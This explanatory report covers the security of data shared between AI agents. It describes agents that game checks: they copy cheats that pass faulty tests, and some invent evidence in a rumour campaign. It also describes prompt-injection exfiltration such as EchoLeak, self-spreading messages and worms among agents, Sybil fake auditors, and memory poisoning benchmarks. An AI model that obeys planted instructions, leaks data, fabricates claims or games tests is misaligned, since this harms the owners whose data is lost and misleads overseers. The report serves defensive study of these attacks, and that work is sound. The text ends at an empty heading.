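# Protecting Data Shared Between AI Agents Against Poisoning and Exfiltration

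## What agents share, and how shared data is poisoned or stolen

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans steps, calls tools, keeps memory and may hand work to other agents. The tools can be almost anything software can reach, such as a database, a web search or a mailbox, so most of the data an agent works on comes from outside it, and much of what it produces goes to others. Attackers can plant harmful content in the data that agents read (poisoning) or make agents send private data to people who have no right to it (exfiltration).

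Defences draw on cryptography, access control and protected hardware, and they differ considerably in what they guarantee. A mathematical check or a fixed rule can verify some properties of data, such as whether anyone has altered a file. The guarantees are much weaker for properties that depend on what the data means.

### Two firms and one question

Suppose that a firm named Alder makes industrial pumps and a firm named Birch makes the rubber seals inside them. Some pumps have begun to leak, and both firms want to know which batches of seals are causing it. Alder has the repair records, which include its customers' names and addresses. Birch has the production records, which include its rubber recipes and prices. Each firm runs an agent, but neither firm will give the other its whole database. The answer is only a few batch numbers, but finding it requires records from both firms.

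The agents can exchange data over five channels:

- Messages. Alder's agent asks Birch's agent which batches shipped in March and receives a few sentences in reply.
- Tool results. Alder's agent queries a database that Birch has opened to it, and the rows come back as text for the model to read.
- Shared files. Both agents read and edit a spreadsheet of failed pumps in a common folder.
- Memory. Alder's agent saves notes about how Birch numbers its batches and loads them again the following week.
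- Model updates. The firms train a joint model to predict leaks. Each trains it on records that stay in-house and sends out only the resulting changes to the model's numbers, an arrangement that engineers call federated learning.

Two open protocols have become common for this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links agents to tools and data sources. In July 2026 its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Agent2Agent (A2A) links agents to other agents. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents use to find it and send it tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back A2A, and it already runs in supply chains and finance, so the example of Alder and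 Birch is plausible.

Agents from two firms are harder to protect than agents from one, because no one oversees both firms. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, note that agents from different organisations have no common authority to vouch for their identities, and that each organisation keeps its own logs. Separate logs make it harder to establish provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what has handled it. Models add to the difficulty because they blend all their input as they compute, so the output isn't labelled with the sentence that caused it. If Birch's agent passes on something false, Alder may notice a bad decision and have no way to trace it back.

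The firms will want a mediated channel between their agents that enforces the terms of the exchange. A working term for this is "data bridge", meaning a channel through which one party's data reaches another party's agent under stated rules. People who build agents have no settled meaning for the phrase, and the UK government's *UK-US data bridge* (2023) already uses it for a decision that lets personal data flow to another country without further safeguards.

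### How planted text turns into stolen data

Environmental poisoning means planting harmful content in the web pages, shared files, tool results, messages or memory that agents read. The attacker does not need to break into anything. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of agent memory, the attacker only puts text on a web page, in a tool's output or in a storage area that another agent can write to, and the victim's agent picks it up during its normal work. The attacker cannot read the victim's private memories or change existing ones.

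Some poison is simply false information. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, using software that sits between an agent and its tools and rewrites the results before the agent receives them. The agents had to judge factual claims from ten retrieved passages each. Without interference, five agents got 7.9 percent of their verdicts wrong on average. The figure rose to 40.2 percent with one poisoned passage in ten, 55.8 percent with three and 57.9 percent with five. Those percentages exclude cases in which an agent declined to judge. The models date from 2024, so the numbers are out of date, but the finding on style may hold for longer. Poison written in the flat prose of a news agency did more damage (54.8 percent) than formal text full of citations (42.4) or hedged rumour (36.9). Filters have very little to detect in such plain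 text. In the firms' spreadsheet, the poison could be two transposed digits, such as batch 4417 where the record should have 4471.

Data can also be poisoned with prompt injection, which is text that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. This is the usual way that poisoning leads to exfiltration. For example, someone could add a remark to the spreadsheet saying that whoever compiles the answer should attach the full customer list. Alder's agent reads the remark, has access to the list and can send messages to outsiders, so the list leaves the firm if the model complies.

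Security practitioners call this combination of abilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, describes the proposal that no agent should have all three at once. For example, an email agent might read mail only from trusted senders, or write only to approved recipients. According to the brief, however, such limits make agents less useful.

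In 2025, an attacker could steal confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's mail and documents, by sending a single email. Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs found the flaw, called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack worked. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for the model. When the employee later asks Copilot about an internal matter, its search retrieves the email alongside confidential material. The model follows the instructions and writes confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loads the image automatically, without a click, and the request for the image sends the details to the attacker's server.

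Researchers at Aim Labs got past Copilot's classifier for injected instructions, its filter for outside links and its list of approved domains for images. They built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately; Microsoft repaired its servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. The flaw scored 9.3 on the standard ten-point severity scale, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection that caused concrete exfiltration in a production system, but the software developer Simon Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

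Copilot had permission to read both the email and the employee's files, so stronger passwords or better logins would not have helped.

### Why ordinary service security does not carry over

Companies have connected their software services for decades and have good tools for doing it safely. One service proves its identity, and the other checks what that identity is allowed to do. The program behind these checks follows logic that its developers fixed in advance, and the data it processes does not change that logic.

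*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of protected hardware for agents, argues that agents break this arrangement. The model uses the content it is given to decide which tool to call, which records to fetch and which tasks to delegate. Anyone who supplies part of that content can influence all three decisions without needing login credentials.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older problem that web developers have largely solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the field's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model doesn't allow this separation because it receives instructions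 and data as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Marking outside text as data makes an attack harder, but David C, who wrote the article, thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with real privileges that outsiders can talk into misusing them, and limiting the damage with rules that sit outside the model.

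Permissions are also less precise between agents than between ordinary services, which pass them as credentials with an exact scope. When a manager at Alder tells the agent to find the bad batches and give Birch what it needs, the instruction grants permission without defining its exact scope. It then passes down a chain of agents, any of which may shorten it, misread it or add injected text to it. Forough and colleagues know of no standard mechanism that proves the last action in such a chain stayed within what the user first authorised. Agents also accumulate context from session to session, so there is more to steal from them than from a service that keeps nothing between requests.

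Under one simple rule, which David C credits to an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model's privileges drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. The rule is attractive because software can enforce it without understanding the text. Applied strictly, though, it would stop Alder and Birch from getting their answer, which requires both the repair records and Birch's reply. Alder's agent would lose access to the records as soon as it read the reply.

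### Four adversaries

Forough and colleagues sort attackers into four classes by what they control.

| Adversary | What it controls | What it could do to Alder and Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Only the content that an agent reads | Plant a remark in the spreadsheet or on a web page |
| Co-tenant | Another program on the same cloud hardware | Infer secrets from timing and memory traffic |
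| Infrastructure operator | The cloud's management software and hardware settings | Read Alder's records in memory, or alter unprotected traffic |
| Compromised agent | A participant in the exchange itself | Send false batch data from inside Birch's own systems |

The survey lists these attackers from weakest to strongest, though the last two are strong in different ways. An operator can see everything in an ordinary machine's memory, while a compromised agent may see much less but sends messages with genuine credentials.

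The main defence against the operator is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area meant to stop the operator from reading or changing the code and memory inside it. The hardware can also sign a statement of which code is running there, a process called remote attestation. Forough and colleagues find that TEEs also help somewhat against co-tenants. A TEE does not stop the outside attacker's planted text. An agent that obeys an injected instruction can leak data through its own messages even if the hardware protects its memory.

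### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Alder and Birch can share one secret key, or each can publish a key for encrypting data and keep a different one secret for decrypting it. Either way, a stranger who copies the traffic can't read it. But Birch's agent has to decrypt Alder's records before its model can use them. The records are then unencrypted in memory, where an infrastructure operator can find them, and in the model's context, where an injected instruction can make the model reveal them. Some cryptographic methods can compute on data without revealing it, but Forough and colleagues put their overhead at a factor of 100 to 10,000 and consider that impractical for interactive work with large models.

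A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the common SHA-256. If someone changes one digit of Birch's batch file, the string changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. So if Alder has the correct hash *h* from a reliable source, its software can compute *H*(file) for the copy it received and confirm that the copy is intact if *H*(file) = *h*. The source of *h* must be reliable because an attacker who can replace the file can often also replace a hash stored beside it.

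Digital signatures address that problem. Birch keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. To sign a message *m*, Birch's software computes *s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*)). Alder's software runs Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *s*), which succeeds only if the holder of Birch's private key signed exactly that message. A2A uses this method for agent cards. *A2A v1.0*, a developer's guide (Ghumare, 2026), describes how software puts the card into a standard form, because a stray space would change the hash, and then signs it. The receiving side verifies the signature before using the address on the card. An attacker can then no longer copy Birch's card and swap in a different address unnoticed. Alder must still decide whether to deal with the organisation behind the key. The card's descriptions can also contain injected text, which a signature does not remove.

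A valid signature shows who sent a message and that it is unchanged, but not that the message is true, harmless or recent. If a planted remark has misled Birch's agent, the agent will sign the wrong batch number and the signature will verify. Last month's reply will also verify today, and the recipient can't tell from the signature that it is old unless the signed text includes a date or a one-time number.

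Public-key encryption and signatures also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. That assumption weakened on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers, using unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and see no immediate threat to the public. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a New York Times report that one of them is elliptic-curve cryptography, the family that includes the signature scheme in Ghumare's sample code. Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys of the same type on 15 March 2027, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Firms can keep the same design and switch to replacement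 algorithms, which the companies say these weaknesses do not affect. A separate Anthropic result does concern two of the replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

### Five properties to keep apart

A defence that secures one property of shared data often leaves the others alone, so it pays to name them separately.

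| Property | What it means for Alder and Birch | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Known origin | The reply came from Birch's agent | A signature, given the right public key |
| Unchanged content | The batch number is the one that Birch sent | A hash from a reliable source, or a signature |
| Secrecy | Outsiders cannot read the customer list | Encryption, and a TEE while an agent uses the data |
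| Permitted flow | The list goes only to recipients whom Alder has approved | Fixed rules on where data may go |
| Truthful content | The batch really did go into the leaking pumps | Independent records, or an inspection |

Keeping data secret is different from controlling where it may go, though people often confuse the two. An encrypted link protects the customer list on its way to Birch as well as it protects a batch number, but rules are needed to determine whether the list should be sent at all. The most developed form of such rules is information-flow control, which labels data and blocks any action the labels forbid. MCP has begun to offer simpler hooks. Since July 2026, each web request has carried the tool's name in its header, so a gateway can refuse a call without opening the message. A March post on tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also discusses proposals to mark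 which tools read private data, see untrusted content or can exfiltrate data, so that an agent's software can detect when one session has all three. These marks are useful only if whoever wrote them was honest.

The properties can also conflict. Secure aggregation is a protocol that reveals the sum of many firms' model updates but not the individual updates. This keeps each firm's update secret, but it also hides the update from an inspector who would check it for poison.

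Forough and colleagues do not include truthful content among their nine security goals for agents, and they warn that "attested identity is not the same as truthfulness". A flow rule could keep the customer list inside Alder even after the model had obeyed the remark in the spreadsheet, but the transposed batch number does not break any flow rule. It goes to the right recipient over an encrypted link with a valid signature, so somebody has to open a leaking pump and read the number on the seal to find the error.

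## Microsoft's test network: one message that spread from agent to agent

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents interacted every day. The researchers were looking for failures that tests of a single agent miss. They sent ordinary messages from ordinary accounts and didn't break into anything, so the results are fairly direct evidence of how much signatures and verified identities could protect an exchange like the one between Alder and Birch.

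### The platform

Each agent acted for one person, and a person could have more than one agent. The agents ran on a mix of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 variants. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so it could act without a request from its owner. The agents kept their context between activations and had accumulated weeks of conversation by the time of the tests. Agents could post on a public forum, send private messages, schedule meetings, pay each other and trade in a marketplace.

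The platform had some basic protections. Agents voted each other's contributions up or down, and an agent with a low score lost access to certain tools. Agents had to wait 30 minutes between posts and could use their tools only a limited number of times.

Microsoft Research gives no success rates, so the post shows that these attacks can work but not how often they do. It also doesn't say which model each victim agent used, so the victims may have been running older models such as GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But newer models may be vulnerable too. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, reports that even GPT-5 struggled in the network.

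### Six agents in a ring

For the first attack, the researchers used a group of six agents, each with access to its owner's wallet and private data. They sent one agent a single message that presented the task as a game. The message told the agent to fetch its owner's private data, send the data back, and forward the same instructions to another agent chosen from the directory.

All six agents complied. After six hops the message returned to the first agent, and it kept circulating for over 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then the attacker had everyone's data. The message had also set off more than 100 model calls, which the agents' owners paid for. The 30-minute wait didn't apply to this attack because it used private messages rather than posts.

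To spread, the message needed only agents that follow a peer's instructions and have a directory, a message tool and something worth stealing, whereas a conventional computer worm copies itself by exploiting a software flaw. Huang and colleagues later wrote that such messages went through more than 100 agents, but the original report gives the number as six.

### A rumour and a go-between

In the second attack, the researchers privately manipulated one agent into posting a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously. They then nudged a few more agents to upvote the post and comment on it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted the warning. Some agents invented evidence, claiming that the accused had been probing for access permissions. One agent objected and received more downvotes than upvotes. The reputation system, meant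 to protect the platform, helped the rumour spread. To any agent that reads the forum later, dozens of agents appear to have witnessed the suspicious behaviour.

Another attack extracted private data through an intermediary agent. The target agent held its owner's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, emergency contact and details of a disability accommodation. The attacker sent a single message to a second agent, giving it an invented job of helping the target and reporting back, and never contacted the target directly. The second agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, obtained all four details within five messages and passed them on to the attacker.

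The go-between had rewritten the request in its own words, so the target received nothing that pointed to the attacker, and a filter that searches for known attack text would have found no match. Microsoft Research notes that the pattern is visible only to someone who can follow messages across the whole network, which no single agent can do.

### Three auditors with one owner

The remaining attack exploited the victim's caution by directing it to verify a false story with other agents the attacker controlled. The researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names, which required only the normal sign-up. Each agent wrote to the victim about the same fictitious audit, in different words and at slightly different times, and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it.

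Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had actually corresponded with, a summary of each conversation, and the number and times of the messages. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its standing instructions. Some agents refused, and one of them said that several accounts saying the same thing does not prove they have authority.

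Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces the idea to a 2002 paper by Douceur and warns that the attack threatens any process that treats the number of agents as a signal. An attacker can register extra identities or take over existing agents.

The victims could not have solved the problem by reading the messages more carefully, as Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proved with a small example. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that two reports, each right 70 percent of the time, both support it. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that the claim is true is 0.70. If the reports are independent, it is

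0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.845.

The reports are worded identically in both cases, so no rule based only on the text can give the right answer in both. The recipient needs to know where the reports came from.

Bara also measured how badly the mistake can mislead. A small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue, and a program combined the estimates as if they were independent. Its ranges should have contained the true revenue 95 percent of the time. They did so 94.0 percent of the time with one report on one memo, and 92.7 percent with 16 reports on 16 separate memos. With 32 reports on the same memo, they did so only 26.3 percent of the time, because the program had become far too confident. Three honest agents at Birch that all read the same faulty database would mislead Alder in the same way.

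A provenance record can show that two reports share a source, but not prove that they share none, since both may depend on something that nobody recorded.

Public reputation systems have the same problem. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a blockchain-based scheme for AI agents. On the Base blockchain, the study flagged 92.6 percent of feedback as coming from Sybil identities. The rate was the same for feedback with a payment proof attached, because raters declared the proofs themselves and the protocol did not check them against real payments.

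As one remedy, *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to a legal entity that has passed an identity check, so that new identities are harder to create and somebody is accountable for each one. Microsoft's platform already tied agents to people, but the three auditors still got through, so the receiving software must also look up each agent's owner and count agents with the same owner as one source. An attacker who controls three registered companies, or who has taken over agents at three honest ones, would still pass.

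### The OpenClaw worm

Microsoft demonstrated its attack on six agents. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial on OpenClaw, an open-source agent with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw loads text files at the start of every session and treats them as its instructions. The worm gets an agent to add text to one of these files. When the next session starts, the agent follows the added text and then passes the worm on to other agents in shared channels.

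The researchers counted a trial as a success only if the worm stayed in the file, carried out its task and spread. It did all three in 63 percent of 2,250 trials. The rate ranged from 40 percent with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent with Minimax-M2.5. Infected agents could make up to three attempts per trial. On the first attempt alone, the rates were lower, ranging from 22 to 62 percent.

The worm's success rate also depended on how it reached an agent. It succeeded in 82 percent of trials when it came inside an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace, 55 percent when another agent sent the text directly and 51 percent when it came from a web page. In tests of up to five hops, chains that relied on agents to repeat the text averaged 3.0 hops, because the instructions became vaguer each time an agent repeated them. Chains that spread through an add-on, which is the same file every time, averaged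 4.8 hops.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at the protections that people use. Of the 36 configuration backups they found in public, 29 required callers to authenticate. Authentication didn't protect against the worm, which acts inside a session that has already passed the check. Restricting the commands that an agent may run stopped the worm's task, but infected agents went on infecting others. Only a sandbox, an isolated environment that discards all file changes at the end of the session, also kept the worm from staying in the file and spreading. None of the 36 backups and none of 14 active deployments had one switched on. The drawback of a sandbox is that it also discards the owner's legitimate changes.

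All of these trials took place on one machine, without human bystanders or the usual traffic of a busy channel. The researchers expect a real outbreak to be slower.

### Warnings as a defence

Some agents on Microsoft's platform became harder to attack, although no one had instructed them to resist. One began posting warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general line about protecting its owner's data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and new agents adopted the norm before they faced an attack. The defence spread through the same forum as the rumour, and an agent has no reliable way to tell a sound norm from a planted one. Microsoft Research reports the effect as an early sign and did not measure it.

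*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) measured the effect of warnings. The researchers used an automated search to write texts that persuade agents to adopt an idea or carry out an action, and then to pass the text on. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost completely immune to these texts. The warning still worked when the researchers reran the search specifically to defeat it, and some of the warned agents persuaded infected agents to clean their files.

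Zhang and colleagues had much less success with written rules. The strictest set they tried lowered the worm's success rate from 65 to 37 percent. In the typical failure, the model found the rule and the worm's instructions in the same trusted file and followed whichever was more specific. The two studies used different models and different attack texts, so their results don't show how much a warning helps in general.

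The choice of model makes a large difference, and a newer model isn't always safer. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the action texts, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When they built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, the same search failed to produce a text that spread through posts alone. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts, but none spread very successfully. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its own testing system had found self-replicating injections, but only in simulated environments (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*).

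### Cheating that needs no attacker

In all these attacks, someone wrote a malicious text. Shared data can also be corrupted unintentionally. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. Their instructions told them to report an impossible task and forbade code that merely fitted the test.

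Agents that worked alone broke the rule 7 percent of the time. In teams, they could open a shared record that listed their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents could also start cheating without a planted example. In one set of teams, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it.

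Rejecting the cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it also cheated. Warnings were less effective once the record labeled a cheat "accepted". After an honest agent's warning, 82 percent of agents cheated if the cheat already had that label, compared with 20 percent if it had no label.

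Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, however, the second problem came up in the same conversation, and 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record.

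The experiments cover only programming tasks with a faulty test, and 14 of the 17 used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Still, something similar could happen in the spreadsheet that Alder and Birch share. If Birch's agent fills a gap with an invented batch number and the sheet's format check marks the row as valid, Alder's agent could follow that example.

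### What signatures and verified identity would have changed

Credentials work well against impostors. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes systems that recognise an agent only by its position in the workflow. When a call fails and the system retries, another program can answer instead of the agent, and the system accepts the reply. A signature check would expose the substitute because it doesn't have the agent's private key. None of Microsoft's attacks depended on this kind of impersonation.

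| Case | Who sent the data | Effect of signatures and verified identity |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute program | An impostor | Stopped |
| Three auditors | Real accounts with one hidden owner | Stopped, if the recipient counts owners |
| Message among six agents | Genuine agents | Traced |
| False accusation | Genuine agents | Traced, if someone keeps the private messages |
| Questionnaire | A genuine go-between | Traced, if someone keeps the private messages |
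| OpenClaw worm | Genuine agents, or an add-on's publisher | Traced |
| Copied cheating | Genuine agents | Untouched |

Tracing the attacker is harder than the table suggests, because a signature on the questionnaire identifies the go-between, whose owner knew nothing about it. An investigator also needs the earlier private message and some reason to connect it to the questionnaire. Microsoft Research recommends that platforms keep clear records of which agent told what to whom. One company can do this on its own platform, but Alder and Birch keep separate logs and would have to combine them.

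A signature could do more against the OpenClaw worm if it covered the instruction file. If the owner signed the file with a key that the agent cannot use, software could refuse to load an altered copy at the next start. But the owner would have to approve every legitimate change, and the agent could still obey a planted message during the current session.

Copied cheating may have no culprit. In the teams where Vaid planted nothing, every entry in the record came from a real teammate, and the label "accepted" was accurate because the code had passed the check, but the check itself was wrong. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which check the content better and don't depend on who sent it.

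Some fixed rules would help even when every sender is genuine. Microsoft Research proposes limiting how many times agents may forward a message. Software outside the model can count the hops without interpreting the text, and a limit of two would have confined the message to three of the six agents. That limit would not have affected the questionnaire, which, like any ordinary request for help, needed only one go-between.

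## Poisoned memory that outlives the session

The OpenClaw worm survived a restart because it got into a file that the agent loads as instructions every time it starts. Many agents also keep a larger memory, which they search when a new task comes in. Text planted there can sit unused for weeks and then affect a task unrelated to the attacker, after the email or web page that carried it is gone.

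### How agent memory works

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so separate software has to save what the agent will need later. Alder's agent, for example, might go through these steps:

1. Write. When a session with Birch's agent ends, the software takes the record of that session, including messages and tool results.
2. Summarise. A model condenses the record into short notes, such as "Birch's batch numbers begin with the year".
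3. Store. The software saves the notes in a database and may link them to older notes or merge them.
4. Retrieve. When a new task arrives, the software looks for notes that resemble the request and gives them to the model along with it.
5. Act. The model plans and calls tools with those notes in view, and the results go into the next write.

Poison usually enters at the first step, because the record includes whatever the agent has read. Later steps can make it worse. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a supplier's PDF with a planted payment instruction that is valid only until 30 June. An agent reads the PDF in May and saves the payment details without the expiry date. On 13 July, it pays an invoice into an obsolete account.

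### The MemoryDojo benchmark

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one piece of poison gets through these steps. The researchers built 155 task sequences, up to 60 sessions long, from four domains: office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. In most tests, they added the attacker's text to one tool result in the first session and then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. The attacker had a fixed goal, such as sending $10 to a certain account. Each session started with a fresh context, so the text could affect later sessions only through memory.

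The tests covered five open-source memory systems. A-MEM saves each session as a note, links it to related notes and sometimes revises those notes. Graphiti turns sessions into a graph of people, things and relations, and its search returns only the relations. Letta has a searchable archive and a small "core" memory that the model sees in every session. Mem0 keeps short facts that a model extracts. Memora also keeps such facts but links them to the original episodes.

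The main measures follow the poison from storage to action:

- Insertion success rate is the share of runs in which memory contains at least part of the poison, word for word or reworded, after the session in which it arrived.
- Retrieval success rate is the share of later sessions in which the retrieved notes contain poison.
- Task-level behavioural reach is the share of later tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
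- Behavioural reach is the share of runs in which the agent does so at least once.
- Persistence and propagation describe the sessions that retrieved poison. Persistence means that the original entries came back, and propagation means that the poison came from entries created or changed later. A session can show both.

The researchers also had a second model rewrite the poison for each memory system, using feedback from separate practice tasks. The table gives the results, in percent, for sequences within one domain, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model. The last column shows the task-level reach of the original poison.

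| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Tasks affected | Runs affected | Tasks affected, original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98 | 93 | 44 | 71 | 21 |
| Graphiti | 100 | 31 | 9 | 30 | 8 |
| Letta | 96 | 72 | 46 | 51 | 15 |
| Mem0 | 77 | 72 | 21 | 40 | 8 |
| Memora | 99 | 93 | 30 | 67 | 20 |

The systems also retrieved different amounts of text (up to five notes in A-MEM, 20 facts in Mem0), so the differences don't come only from how each one stores memories.

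### Stored, retrieved and acted on

Nearly every system stored the poison, but storing it did not mean the agent would later retrieve it or act on it. Graphiti stored it in every run but retrieved it in fewer than a third of later sessions, probably because its search leaves out the full text of past sessions. A-MEM retrieved it almost every time, yet the agent acted on it in less than half of the tasks. The gap between retrieval and action was wider with some other models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta supplied the poison in every later session, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 15 percent of tasks.

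A scan of the database would therefore overstate the danger. Monitoring only the session in which the poison arrives would miss attacks that succeed later. With A-MEM, the optimised text worked immediately in 19 percent of runs but succeeded at some later point in 71 percent.

The poison also spread to other memory entries. When an agent follows a planted instruction, the next memory write records its action, which then looks like a precedent. Among the A-MEM sessions that retrieved optimised poison, 63 percent retrieved at least one entry that the system had created or changed after the original attack. Deleting the first poisoned note would not have removed these entries.

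In sequences that mixed all four domains, the poison worked much less often outside the domain it was written for. With Letta, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 38 percent of tasks within that domain and 6 percent outside it, although Letta retrieved the poison almost equally often in both cases (58 and 55 percent). With A-MEM, the rate fell from 22 to 4 percent, and with Graphiti from 11 percent to zero. The models apparently often ignored an instruction unrelated to the task.

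Yang and colleagues then filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before the attack, which is closer to regular use, so the poison had to compete with other notes. Letta's agent never acted on the poison, and no system's agent did so in more than 6 percent of tasks. But in 45 percent of runs with Memora, the agent still acted on it at least once, and an attacker may need only one payment to the wrong account.

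Chen and colleagues found higher rates in a test using 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The poison stayed in memory in 84.2 percent of cases, the agent recalled it in 76.1 percent and adopted it in 53.7 percent, and the full attack succeeded in 50.3 percent. They designed each later task to bring up the planted rule, whereas most MemoryDojo tasks had no special connection to it. The largest drop came between recall and adoption, when the model had to decide, with no fixed rule, whether to use what it had recalled.

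### Contamination from one agent to the next

Agents can also pass contamination along when they hand over work. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, simulated a line of four agents (a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator). Each had its own instructions and context, and all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. Wang planted content, such as a false fact or an order to always recommend Python, only in the planner. A separate model judged whether each agent's output reflected the planted content.

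In 100 runs without checks, the planner's output was contaminated 40 times, the executor's 47, the specialist's 72 and the validator's 75. At least one agent's output was contaminated in 78 runs, and an inspector who read only the planner's output would have missed 38 of them.

Another 200 runs had a check at every handover. In half of them, software compared the material with trusted reference outputs, and no final output was contaminated. In the other half, an anomaly detector let through 4 contaminated outputs in 100. The first check needs references produced before the contamination, and Alder and Birch have none because nobody has answered their question yet. Wang also tried a check without references, in which a fresh copy of the model reviews the output in a separate context. Across eight models, this reduced contamination by 20 to 79 percent, with a median of 36.5 percent. When GPT-4o-mini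 reviewed its own answer within the contaminated context, the contamination rate stayed at 75 percent.

A filter built to detect contamination can miss it in a summary. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 pairs of online discussions. The two discussions in each pair differed only in the first agent to reply, which was hostile in one and constructive in the other. Later agents had neutral instructions and saw a running summary plus the message they were answering. A standard classifier scored every text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the limit.

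Every summary passed, and those from hostile discussions averaged 0.085, far below the limit. But the replies written after them averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the constructive discussions. The summaries no longer contained the insults, but they still described a fight, and later agents joined in. Wang and colleagues call this memory laundering. Some of the effect came from the message that agents could read directly. When agents saw only the summary, the gap between hostile and constructive discussions shrank from 0.140 to 0.097.

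Cleaning the finished summary reduced the gap only to 0.086, while cleaning each message before the model summarised it reduced the gap to less than 0.001. The comparison is slightly biased towards early cleaning, because that method also cleaned the message that the next agent read directly. The experiment covers only toxicity, and the gap was much smaller with Llama-3.1-8B (0.015 without any defence). Still, Alder would do well to inspect Birch's replies before its agent turns them into notes, while the original wording is still available.

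### Stores that several users share

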